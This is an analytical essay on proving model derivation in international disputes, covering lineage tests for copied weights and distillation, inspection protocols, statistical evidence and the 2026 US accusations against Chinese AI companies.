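The top row shows why tribunals want a prima facie case first. If A has little evidence and derivation looks only 10 percent likely, even the more telling refusal leaves the judge almost undecided. The same refusal would damage B's case much more if A already had good logs and a strong lineage test.

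The result is sensitive to the 10 percent figure. If an innocent B would refuse a protected inspection 30 percent of the time, the ratio falls to about 3.2 and the judge ends up at 76 percent. B could have several reasons for refusing that are unrelated to M. It might distrust the expert or object on principle to foreign inspectors. The company's records might also reveal other wrongdoing, such as pirated books in the training data or chips bought in breach of another country's export controls.

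B's past behaviour would help the judges estimate how often it refuses access when it is innocent. Its refusal over N is weak evidence if it has never given foreigners access to any of its models, but much stronger evidence if it admitted inspectors for five other models and refused only for N.

States would also adapt. Once refusing hurt B's case, a guilty B would have more reason to accept the inspection and try to fool the inspector. If guilty states refused only 60 percent of the time, the ratio would fall from 9.5 to 6. That would be worthwhile if the inspection worked, since evidence from N itself is more useful than a guess about why B refused access to it. But if B could easily fool the inspector, the new arrangement would mostly help guilty states look co-operative.

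These numbers concern derivation only. The refusal might be much weaker evidence of attribution, if the company had made the decision alone.

### B's secrets

B's strongest ground for refusing is that weights are easy to steal. Someone with a copy of N can run it, fine-tune it and sell the result, and B cannot take the copy back. A court should accept this as a good reason not to give the weights to A's experts. It is a weaker reason to refuse to let a neutral expert test the weights on the company's own computers, and weaker still as a reason to withhold a list of the training data's sources.

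So the judges should ask what B is protecting and whether some other form of access would protect it. As Canada – Aircraft shows, B may find the safeguards inadequate. It should then have to say what is wrong with them and propose better ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for short-notice inspections. The inspected state may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers, but if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to offer another way to address the inspectors' concern.

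B might call N's weights a state secret instead of a trade secret. This claim sounds weightier, and the ICJ did not challenge such claims from Britain or Serbia. But it fits poorly with B's likely defence on attribution, that N is a private company's product and the government had nothing to do with it. If B classified the weights before the dispute began, A can ask why the government cared so much about a commercial chatbot. The reason might be innocent, since governments also protect private firms' technology when it has military uses. The claim would look more suspect if B classified the weights a week after A's complaint.

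Inspectors have met similar resistance from Iraq, which submitted incomplete declarations, and from Iran, which denied them access. A treaty body for AI models could have a right of access that the ICJ lacks, if the treaty made refusing an inspection a breach in itself. B would then be liable for the refusal, and the inspectors would not have to treat the refusal as proof of derivation.

### A's secrets

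A also has secrets, and if it refuses to show M or the order of M's training data, nobody can check the tests that depend on them. The judges can then give A's evidence less weight because B had no chance to test it, and they need no adverse inference to do so.

The judges could sometimes reasonably draw an inference against A. Suppose they offer to have a neutral expert check whether M itself started from an open model that N's developer also used, and A refuses. By the same arithmetic as before, the judges should consider how often a state with a sound case would turn down such an offer. If it rarely would, the refusal supports B's theory that M and N share a common ancestor.

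Intelligence is harder to protect, because its value often depends on nobody knowing how a state got it. When the United States left the Nicaragua case, it said much of its evidence was highly sensitive and that it would not show that evidence to a court with two judges from Warsaw Pact countries. A government could raise the same objection today. The judges who decided the Myanmar case included a Chinese national, Xue Hanqin, and an American, Sarah Cleveland. The United States and China would each be reluctant to show those judges intelligence about the other's AI companies.

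A could keep the intelligence out of court and use it only to decide what to ask for. If a spy reports that the company stored M's answers in a particular set of files, A can ask the judges to call for those files without saying why. The request has to be specific enough to be useful without exposing the spy, which won't always be possible.

### Inspections that could protect both models

To test a charge of copied weights, the experts have to compare M with N without showing either model to the other side. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar problem from 1996 to 2002. They designed equipment to check that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without revealing the weapon's design. A detector took detailed measurements inside an "information barrier", and the inspectors saw only a red or green light.

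An equivalent for AI models might work as follows:

1. A and B agree on a comparison program and a threshold, and experts from both sides read the program's code.
2. A neutral body buys several computers and picks one at random, so that neither side can tamper with it beforehand. The computer has no network connection.
3. Each side loads its own model in encrypted form.
4. The program reports "match", "no match" or "inconclusive".
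5. Both sides watch the neutral body destroy the storage drives.

B could cheat by loading a different model and calling it N. The neutral body should therefore check the loaded model against N's public service, just as experts would check a stolen copy. A should also keep a dated record of N's answers from before the dispute, in case the company replaces the public version with one that isn't derived from M. The neutral body should check M in the same way, since A could load a doctored model built from a stolen copy of N.

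This procedure compares only weights, so it would miss distillation. To check for that, the inspector needs to search N's training data. A could supply the answers that M gave to the suspicious accounts, and the inspector could look for them in that data and report only how many turned up. Neither A nor the company would see the other's material. Small edits to the answers would defeat an exact search, so the program should also look for near matches.

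The search works only if B produces the real training data. A treaty could help by requiring developers to deposit a hash of their data when they train a large model. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. It reveals almost nothing about the contents, but it would let an inspector check years later that the developer had not removed anything. It would not show that the developer had declared all the data in the first place. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes checking a declaration against copies of the model saved at different stages of training, partly by testing whether each copy has memorized the data that the developer says it had just seen. The method catches the known ways of cheating it was tested against, but it might miss others.

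Intelligence needs a different safeguard. In 1997, in a dispute with Croatia over military documents, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges ruled that a state could not withhold evidence simply by invoking national security. They suggested that a single judge could read sensitive documents in private, without a transcript, and return any that were irrelevant. A and B could similarly agree on one judge they both trust, who would read A's intelligence and say whether A's public summary of it is fair.

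B would still be unable to question A's source, so a court should not find against B mainly on evidence of this kind. The procedure is better suited to deciding whether A has enough evidence to justify an inspection of N. If A refused even this procedure, the judges should treat its summary as an unsupported assertion.

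## What a lineage test is worth as evidence

Suppose A's experts test N and report a match with M. Before relying on the match, the judges need to know what kind of link the test detects and how often it is wrong. The test's hit rate is the share of derived models it detects, and its false positive rate is the share of unrelated models it reports as related.

Tests differ in how well they protect innocent developers from false positives. If a stated assumption holds, a test with an exact guarantee has a mathematically fixed chance of a false match, however few measurements the experts make. An asymptotic guarantee becomes accurate only as the number of measurements grows, so in practice it is approximate. Researchers have checked other tests only empirically, by running them on models whose history they knew and counting the mistakes.

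### Comparing weights

This kind of test needs the weights of both models. A can run it only if N's weights are public, B admits an inspector, or somebody steals the weights.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that the numbering of units in a neural network is arbitrary. An engineer could swap unit 17 in a layer with unit 900, along with their connections, and the model would behave the same. If two developers start from separate random weights, unit 17 in one model will resemble unit 17 in the other only by chance. Fine-tuning does not renumber the units. The test therefore pairs each unit of M with the most similar unit of N and checks whether the paired units' numbers agree more closely than they would by chance.

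The guarantee is exact provided that M's developer used a training method that treats all units alike, as the usual methods do. It holds however B's company trained N, even if both companies used identical text. Among 21 models with the design of Meta's Llama 2, the test identified all 69 related pairs. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

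A company that copied M could defeat this test by shuffling the units afterwards, which would not change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first works out which units correspond. It works after shuffling but lacks the first test's exact guarantee. On 141 independent pairs, its results were still spread out roughly as a valid test's should be.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool produced no false positives on 107 unrelated pairs of models and matched all 13 derived models to the right parent. But a test with a false positive rate of 2.8 percent would still produce no false positives in 107 trials about one time in twenty. The tool can also estimate each parent's share of a merged model. For Monarch-7B, its estimates for the three parents were within about one percentage point of the recipe the maker had published. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey,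 warns that weight tests are typically weak after merging or distillation unless specifically designed to handle these cases.

None of these comparisons shows who copied whom. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a third model from the same family. Suppose two companies separately fine-tune the same parent model. The paths from the parent to its two children usually point in unrelated directions. The paths from one child to the parent and to the other child point in similar directions, because both undo that child's own training. If the two fine-tuning changes are equally large and at right angles, the cosine between the paths, which measures how well they align, is 0 at the parent and $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ at the child. The model with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent.

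With one such third model, the method picked the right parent in 95.3 percent of decisions across 16 families of language models. It was less accurate at distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings, averaging 82.4 percent. So A could use it to answer a claim that M came from N, but would find it harder to rule out a common ancestor. The method also needs models with matching internal dimensions, and Li and colleagues have not validated it against deliberate tampering.

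### Comparing outputs

A can compare the models' answers without B's help. The test in Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, works as follows:

1. The tester draws random short prompts, leaving out any with an obvious continuation.
2. N and M each predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word), and the tester counts how often they agree.
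3. The tester also counts how often N agrees with each of several control models, which resemble M but are not ancestors of N.
4. The test reports a link if N agrees with M significantly more often than with every control.

In two collections totaling more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the links the test reported were real, and the test found 80 to 90 percent of all real links. Those models were fine-tuned or had similar light modifications, so the results are little evidence of how well the test detects distillation. A match shows only that two models are unusually similar. It can't show which was derived from the other, because M agrees with N exactly as often as N agrees with M.

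The statistics in the last step account for luck in the choice of prompts, but not for the possibility that N and M agree for a reason other than descent, such as shared training data. Nikolić and colleagues write that they cannot mathematically bound the error this could cause. Using more prompts, which would normally make a test more reliable, made a larger share of the reported links false because the test began to pick up slight similarities between unrelated models. Poor controls increased the share of false links much more. With only four randomly chosen controls on the more varied collection, over nine in ten reported links were wrong.

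*Stemma* (2026) describes another output test, which needs M's probabilities but only ordinary text from N. Like Nikolić and colleagues, its designers assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test. A company that expects its government to end up in court might well train N to answer the test questions differently.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly removes the model closest to N from a list of possible ancestors, until the rest look equally close. The removed models are the suspects. The method's guarantee is asymptotic. As the number of prompts grows, the suspects include all of N's true ancestors with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both in 96 percent of cases and named 2.1 models on average. The guarantee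 mainly protects A against missing a source. It protects an innocent B less, since an unrelated model could become a suspect merely by being closer to N than the others.

Detecting distillation requires a different comparison. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect model with an earlier version of itself, measuring how much better the suspect predicts each possible teacher's answers than the earlier version did. The real teacher should stand out on this measure, and it did for all 19 students that the researchers had trained themselves and for seven publicly released models distilled from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

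It is harder to decide whether the suspect learned from any of the candidates at all. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold for this using models with known teachers, then removed the real teacher from the list to see whether the test would wrongly match the student to another model. Across 19 students, the test made no false matches when the threshold was based partly on other students of the same teacher, but five when that teacher was left out of the data used to set it. M could easily be a teacher that nobody has used to set the threshold.

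The method also failed completely on the seven public models when it had DeepSeek-R1's final answers but not its reasoning. M's developer has M's reasoning, even if users never see it, so A might avoid that problem, though an outside expert could not.

*A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) trains two sets of practice models, one on the teacher model's reasoning and the other only on reference answers, and checks which set the suspect model resembles. In a small experiment, this method caught every distilled model at a 2 percent false positive rate. The experiment used only one, fairly small teacher, so a court should treat the method as a promising idea for now.

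### The order of M's training data

The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which looks for a trace of M's training order in N, protects B much better. If the order was random, a model built without M can match it only by chance, even if trained on the same texts.

This makes the p-value exact. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if N has nothing to do with M's training run. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models and got p-values of at most one in a hundred million for all but six. In three of the weakest cases, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model, so a maker who hid its origin this way would have ended up with a much worse model.

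Ideally A would see the probability N assigns to each text, but A can estimate it from N's ordinary answers. With one sampled answer for each of three million texts, the researchers still got a p-value of 0.00016. A larger run would have cost about $180 at one commercial model's prices in May 2025. The test also works on a part of M's training set that the developer is willing to disclose, such as the order of its Wikipedia articles, so A does not have to reveal the whole set.

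A match shows which model descended from the other. If M had descended from N, N would already have existed when M's developer shuffled the data, so it could not contain a trace of the order. The descent may be indirect, since N's developer might have started from somebody else's derivative of M.

But a dishonest accuser could fake the match by querying N for the probability of each text, sorting the texts by those probabilities, and presenting the result as M's training order. The guarantee therefore protects B only if A can prove that the order existed before N did.

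### Marks planted in M's answers

M's developer can also put a watermark, a statistical pattern invisible to readers, into everything M writes. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into "green" words and the rest, and M chooses green words slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student model trained on M's answers picks up some of that bias. The tester gives N many openings and counts how often it continues with a green word.

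Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give an upper limit for the p-value:

$p \le e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$

where $n$ is the number of openings, $g$ is the share of green words in N's continuations and $\gamma$ is the share expected by chance. If chance gives 50 percent and N chooses green words 55 percent of the time over 2,000 openings, the limit is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. If N chooses them only 51 percent of the time, the limit is about 0.67, which is no evidence at all.

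A stronger mark is easier to detect but makes M's answers worse. Xu and colleagues choose marked words that a student is especially likely to learn. This choice lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same accuracy on school mathematics problems.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, generate text from the teacher under its real key and under many decoy keys that its developer never used, then check which key's text the suspect's answers resemble most. If the suspect never learned from the marked text, the real key is just another random key, so the chance that it ranks first among 1,000 keys is exactly one in 1,000.

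At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the test detected 79 percent of distilled models with one watermark setting and 45 percent with another. Finding no mark is therefore weak evidence of innocence, since in the second setting it only cuts the odds of distillation roughly in half. Further training on unmarked data can also hide the mark from someone who sees only N's answers.

A match shows that M's marked text reached N, which indicates the direction of transfer, but the text could have arrived through scraped web pages or another company's dataset. The key also has to be fixed before the test, because A could otherwise try thousands of keys until one matched N by chance. This evidence could soon matter in real disputes because, as Chang and colleagues report, Anthropic watermarks text from the Claude models it has released since August 2026.

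| Test | Access to N | What a match shows | Protection against false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbering of units in the weights | Full weights | Copied weights or a common ancestor | Exact, if M's training treated all units alike |
| Weight tests that resist shuffling | Full weights | Copied weights or a common ancestor | Empirical |
| Next-word agreement | Text answers | Unusual similarity | Empirical |
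| Distillation test without a mark | Probabilities and an earlier version of N | N moved towards M's answers | Empirical |
| M's training order | Probabilities, or many text answers | N descends from M, perhaps through another model | Exact, if the order was random and fixed before N |
| Planted marks | Text answers | N learned from M's marked text, perhaps by accident | Exact, if the key was random and fixed in advance |

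### From a match to a probability

Li and colleagues also ran the next-word test from Nikolić and colleagues on their own collection. It flagged 146 of 160 derived pairs and one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. The likelihood ratio of a match is therefore

$\dfrac{146/160}{1/2400} = \dfrac{0.9125}{0.000417} \approx 2{,}190$

Suppose a judge who has seen the rest of the evidence thinks there is a 1 percent chance that N derives from M. The odds are 1 to 99. A match multiplies them by 2,190, which gives about 22 to 1, or a probability of 96 percent.

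That figure depends heavily on a single false positive. If the true false positive rate were 0.2 percent, the researchers would have had about a 5 percent chance of seeing at most one false positive in 2,400 pairs, so 0.2 percent is the one-sided 95 percent upper bound. At that rate, the ratio falls to about 460 and the judge's belief to 82 percent. The hit rate matters much less. If it were 80 percent instead of 91, the ratio would fall by only about an eighth.

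Even the upper bound is too low, because it treats the 2,400 pairs as separate trials. The 160 derived models came from 16 families, and pairing each model with the 15 wrong families gives 2,400 pairs, so each model apparently appears 15 times. A model prone to false matches may produce them with several partners. In the worst case, where the pairs carry no more information than 160 independent trials, the upper bound is about 2.9 percent. The ratio is then 31, and the judge's final probability is 24 percent.

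The judge also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. A may have tested N because users noticed that it sounded like M. If the judge's 1 percent already reflects that resemblance, a test that measures resemblance adds less than the calculation suggests.

### Do the control models resemble N?

The unrelated pairs came from different model families, whose training data may have had little in common. N is probably closer to M than those models were to each other. N's developer may have used much of the same web text as M's, including pages where people had posted M's answers.

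Kuditipudi and colleagues found an example in which this kind of overlap would make the next-word test give the wrong answer. Two versions of Pythia, an open model, were trained separately on nearly the same data. They agreed on 79.8 percent of next words, while a model actually fine-tuned from one of them agreed with its parent on only 77.1 percent. None of the ten control models agreed with that parent on more than 65 percent. The test would therefore have wrongly identified one Pythia version as derived from the other, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

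Nobody appears to have measured how often large commercial models that share M's data, but were not derived from M, still match it. If one in five did, the likelihood ratio would be only 4.6. The table shows how probable the judge should consider derivation after a match, for each assumed false positive rate.

| Belief before the match | 0.04% (as measured) | 0.2% (upper bound) | 2.9% (160 trials) | 20% (shared data, invented) |
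|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 69% | 32% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 96% | 82% | 24% | 4% |
| 10% | over 99% | 98% | 78% | 34% |
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% | 97% | 82% |

The hit rate has the same problem, because the 160 derived models were openly published and their makers had no apparent reason to hide anything. If B's company distilled M, or altered N to avoid detection, the test might identify the derivation in far fewer than 91 percent of cases.

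Better controls would make a lineage test stronger evidence. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports an experiment with a watermark test designed to give false positives on 1 percent of texts. The rate was 1.3 to 1.4 percent for students distilled from an unmarked copy of the same teacher, so the researchers recommend including such students among the controls. For N, the controls should include recent models that share M's sources, models trained on web pages collected after M's release, and students of other teachers.

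The two sides would probably disagree about which models count as unrelated. Rawat and colleagues describe modern lineages as already heavily entangled. If a popular model had learned from M, using it as a control would raise the baseline and could hide a real link between M and N. B would want to include that model over A's objection, and neither side might be able to prove the model's history. The exact tests largely avoid this dispute because their false positive rate comes from a random order or key and does not depend on the controls.

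### P-values and repeated tests

If A's expert reports a p-value of 0.01, there would be a 1 percent chance of a result at least this strong if a particular hypothesis, called the null hypothesis, were true. This is different from a 1 percent chance that N is innocent. To calculate the probability of innocence, the judge also needs to know how likely guilt was before the test and how often a guilty model would produce such a result.

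The null hypothesis can be false even when N was not derived from M. In the next-word test, the null hypothesis is that N agrees with M no more often than with the controls. This was false for the Pythia twins, although neither was derived from the other, so their tiny p-value was correct but still led to the wrong conclusion.

Rawat and colleagues had similar trouble with a test for students of OpenAI's o1, a model that uses unusual characters. All four of its known students showed the trait at a statistically significant level, but so did three of nine control models, all from Google's Gemma 3 family. One of those had a p-value of 0.00000000005, though the researchers had no reason to think it had learned from o1, and it showed the trait more weakly than the students did. So the judges should consider the size of an effect as well as its statistical significance.

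Repeated testing produces false alarms even when each test works as designed. Suppose a government institute tests 200 innocent foreign models and flags any with a p-value below 0.05. It should expect to flag about ten. If it also tests one guilty model and flags it, only about one in eleven flagged models is guilty. An expert who tells the court only that the result for one flagged model was "significant at the 5 percent level" leaves out how many models were tested, which the court needs to know to weigh that result.

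The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which makes it 0.00025 for each of the 200 models. The chance of one or more false alarms is then at most 5 percent. Nikolić and colleagues use a slightly more powerful version of this correction for their comparisons with several controls, but neither version can correct for tests that A ran on other models and never mentioned. B should therefore ask for a list of every model, set of prompts and version of N that A tested. The same problem arises with only one suspect if A tried 20 sets of prompts on N and showed the court the best one.

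When a p-value is extremely small, ordinary mistakes become the main concern. Kuditipudi and colleagues found, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$, that a widely used Pythia model had apparently been trained on a different dataset from the one named in its documentation. A mislabelled file is far more likely than a chance result that extreme. If A's expert reports a similar p-value for N, the judges should worry less about chance than about whether the laboratory tested the right files and whether anyone had tampered with them.

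### Experts before the Court

A side can bring its own experts to the ICJ, or the Court can appoint experts under Article 50 of its Statute, as it did with the naval officers in Corfu Channel.

Pulp Mills is an example of scientific evidence being handled badly. Argentina and Uruguay submitted large amounts of conflicting scientific evidence about the river, and some of their scientists addressed the Court as members of the legal teams, so the other side could not cross-examine them. The Court said in 2010 that it would have found them more useful as expert witnesses (para. 167), but it then assessed the science itself without appointing its own experts.

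Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma dissented. They thought lawyers were poorly equipped to settle a complex scientific disagreement alone. In their view, the Court should have appointed experts or had the parties' experts questioned in the open. They also criticised the practice of consulting unnamed specialists in private, because the parties cannot answer advice they never see.

The Court has since used both methods. In Australia's case against Japan over whaling, decided in 2014, lawyers cross-examined scientists from both sides. Japan's expert conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they chose the number of whales to kill, and the Court used this against Japan. The Court appointed two experts in 2016 to examine a disputed stretch of coast between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, and four in 2020 to help assess the damage in Armed Activities.

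By analogy, A should call its experts as witnesses. A few questions in cross-examination, such as how many other models they tested and which controls they rejected, could reveal more than a second written report. The Court should also appoint its own panel, with at least one statistician and one person who has trained large models. The latter could be hard to find because many people with that experience work for M's developer, N's developer or one of their competitors.

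The judges should ask the panel how much more probable the test result is if N derives from M than if it does not, and how uncertain that ratio is. The panel should not have to say whether N derives from M, because that depends partly on logs, witnesses and other evidence that statisticians have no special skill in judging. The judges can weigh the panel's answer with that other evidence, even if they never put a number on their own belief.

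### A protocol fixed in advance

A public dispute in July 2025 shows what happens without an agreed procedure. As Bin Adil and Aamir recount, an anonymous group compared the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and published a correlation of 0.927. People argued about this number for days before anyone compared it with the figures for unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral body could repeat it.

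A court could have much more confidence in a result if the parties followed a protocol like this:

1. Before releasing M, its developer deposits hashes of the weights, the training order and the watermark keys with a neutral body, so that nobody can invent them later.
2. A states whether it alleges copied weights or distillation, and names one main test that can detect it.
3. The court's experts choose the controls after hearing both sides. They include models that share M's sources and have probably read its answers online.
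4. The experts fix the number of prompts, the threshold for a match and the range that counts as inconclusive. They adjust the threshold for every test they plan to run.
5. A neutral laboratory saves a copy of N or, if B refuses, queries the public service through ordinary accounts within a few days. It gives N and the controls code names, so that the analysts do not know which is which.
6. The laboratory reports every result, including failures, with a range for the likelihood ratio. Each side's experts can rerun the analysis under the same secrecy rules.

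B could object that it has to trust the laboratory, and A could object that the company could learn how to disguise N from a published protocol. The experts can meet A's objection by keeping the prompts secret until the test is over. They could deposit a hash of the prompts beforehand to prove that nobody changed them after seeing the results.

A treaty limit of one false match in 10,000 unrelated pairs would be hard to verify for a test with only an empirical record. The experts would need about 30,000 independent trials without a mistake, and there are probably not enough separately trained large models for that. A rule this strict would in practice limit courts to tests of training order, planted marks and unit numbering, whose guarantees do not depend on such trials. If M's developer had planted no marks and kept no record of its training order, A would have only the unit-numbering test,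 which requires N's weights and cannot detect distillation.

A will usually have tested N before going to court, since the result may be the reason for its complaint. That first test can justify a request for an inspection, where a modest probability may be enough. For the judgment, the laboratory should repeat the test with new prompts. A real link should show up again, whereas a chance match from a search through hundreds of models usually will not. A false match caused by shared training data would probably reappear too, so the test also needs good controls.

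## Weighing the American accusations of 2026

The closest real dispute to the one between A and B is between the United States and China. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects electronic intelligence, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian networks, and the FBI investigates federal crimes. They made the accusation in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which they issued to warn American AI companies and explain how to defend against distillation.

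According to the agencies, the six companies have taken billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

| Company | Period | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 |
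| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Distilled Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its own models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Distilled Claude and Gemini models to improve M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 models to improve Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data |

Much of the alleged conduct involves gaining access undetected. The agencies describe requests routed through cloud providers, resellers that hide the user's details, and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". They say the software switches to another route if an American developer blocks one, and that teams of engineers also share premium subscriptions. The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' development work and that it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness".

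### The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

Most of the published detail comes from two American developers that compete with the accused companies. OpenAI wrote to a House of Representatives committee on China on 12 February (Mahmood, 2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models automatically for distillation. Taipei Times (2026) adds that OpenAI based its allegation on an internal review, which linked accounts to DeepSeek employees who had used third-party routers to hide the source of their requests.

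Eleven days later came Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three laboratories:

- DeepSeek, with over 150,000 exchanges. The accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers through data attached to the requests. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others had it grade answers against a list of criteria.
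- Moonshot, with over 3.4 million. The request data matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- MiniMax, with over 13 million. Anthropic caught this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the timing with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. The accusation covers more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to figures carried by Euronext.

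In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, to make Kimi K3, which it had released a week earlier. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

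### The replies

China's government denies the accusations and also argues that distillation is legitimate. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, released on 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce said the American position had no factual or legal basis. It also said that Chinese models were coming out very soon after the American ones and sometimes surpassed them, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

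The ministry's reply to the advisory, on 9 September, made more detailed legal arguments. In the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide. The spokesperson also accused the American companies of abusing a dominant position by imposing unfair terms in their user agreements, such as broad geographic restrictions. The foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

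The companies have said much less. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Anthropic's February accusation when TechInformed reported it, and four of the six companies in the September advisory did not immediately reply to the Associated Press. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied to Kratsios that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Several AI experts also objected that Kratsios had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

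Calling distillation common is not an admission that these six companies distilled Claude or GPT, because a government can deny an allegation and argue in the alternative that the conduct would have been lawful. But a difference in permission weakens the comparison with American companies. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that allows others to distil it, whereas Anthropic does not offer Claude in China at all. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, makes authorization the central distinction. The ministry's complaint about unfair terms is therefore a better answer than its complaint about double standards, although an unfair term does not necessarily give customers a right to ignore it.

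### How the ICJ weighs its sources

The ICJ will probably never hear this dispute, because neither country accepts its jurisdiction in advance. The court's rules on sources are still useful for sorting the evidence.

In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice treated press reports with "great caution", even when they came from serious newspapers, and used them only to support other evidence (para. 62). It warned that widespread reports may all derive from one source, in which case they are worth no more as evidence than that source (para. 63). It gave particular weight to statements by senior officials that admitted something unfavourable to their own state (para. 64), and treated ministers' testimony in their own government's favour with "great reserve" (para. 70).

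After the United States left the case, the State Department published *Revolution Beyond Our Borders*, a booklet of evidence against Nicaragua. Nobody formally submitted it to the Court, but the Court held that it could use the booklet "within limits" (para. 73). It would probably treat the September advisory with similar care.

In the 2005 Armed Activities judgment, the Court also treated with caution material prepared for the case and material from a single source. It preferred evidence from the time of the events, given by people with direct knowledge (para. 61). It paid special attention to testimony that experienced judges had tested by cross-examination. Much of that testimony came from a commission of inquiry that Uganda had set up, so Uganda could not easily dispute the commission's criticism of Ugandan officers.

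UN fact-finding can carry more weight than either side's own material, as it did in the Myanmar case (paras. 97–120), though the Court also considered what standard of proof each UN body had applied. No comparable body appears to have examined the distillation claims. The NSA, CISA and FBI are agencies of one of the two governments in the dispute and do not state what standard of proof they applied.

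By these rules, the best American evidence is Anthropic's and OpenAI's account logs. Computers recorded them at the time, and the engineers who studied them have direct knowledge. But the two companies have published only summaries, written for the public and politicians. Anthropic sells a rival product, and its post says that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, which it has long supported. A court would discount the summaries for that reason and ask for the logs and an engineer the other side could question.

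The accusations also look more numerous than they are because most press accounts of the scale of distillation repeat Anthropic's figures. SCSP reports a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges but notes that its figures for the four companies add up to 45.35 million. The lower total is probably the sum of 28.8 million for Alibaba and the rounded 16 million that Anthropic gave for the other three. SCSP acknowledges that it relies on Anthropic and labels the figures as the provider's allegations. Under the Nicaragua rule, a court would count the repeated figures only once.

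OpenAI's logs provide some corroboration on DeepSeek because they are a separate source. Anthropic also says that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The agencies may have further evidence, since they name Gemini and Grok, which belong to neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. That evidence could have come from Google and xAI or from intelligence, and a court could not judge its worth without knowing its source.

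Admissions would be more persuasive than any of this. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman would not confirm that anyone had distilled Kimi K3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Brockman had a commercial reason to confirm it, so his refusal helps Moonshot slightly, though less since OpenAI's accusation in September. The most promising material for the American side is the more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed. People in China apparently wrote them for their own purposes before any lawsuit, and the Court favors evidence of that kind. The documents would need to concern the six companies, and someone would have to authenticate them.

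Chinese denials deserve as much skepticism as American accusations, because the ministries are defending national companies and Xian works for Moonshot. But the United States would bear the burden of proof, so doubting the denials would not prove its case.

### Did the companies take the outputs?

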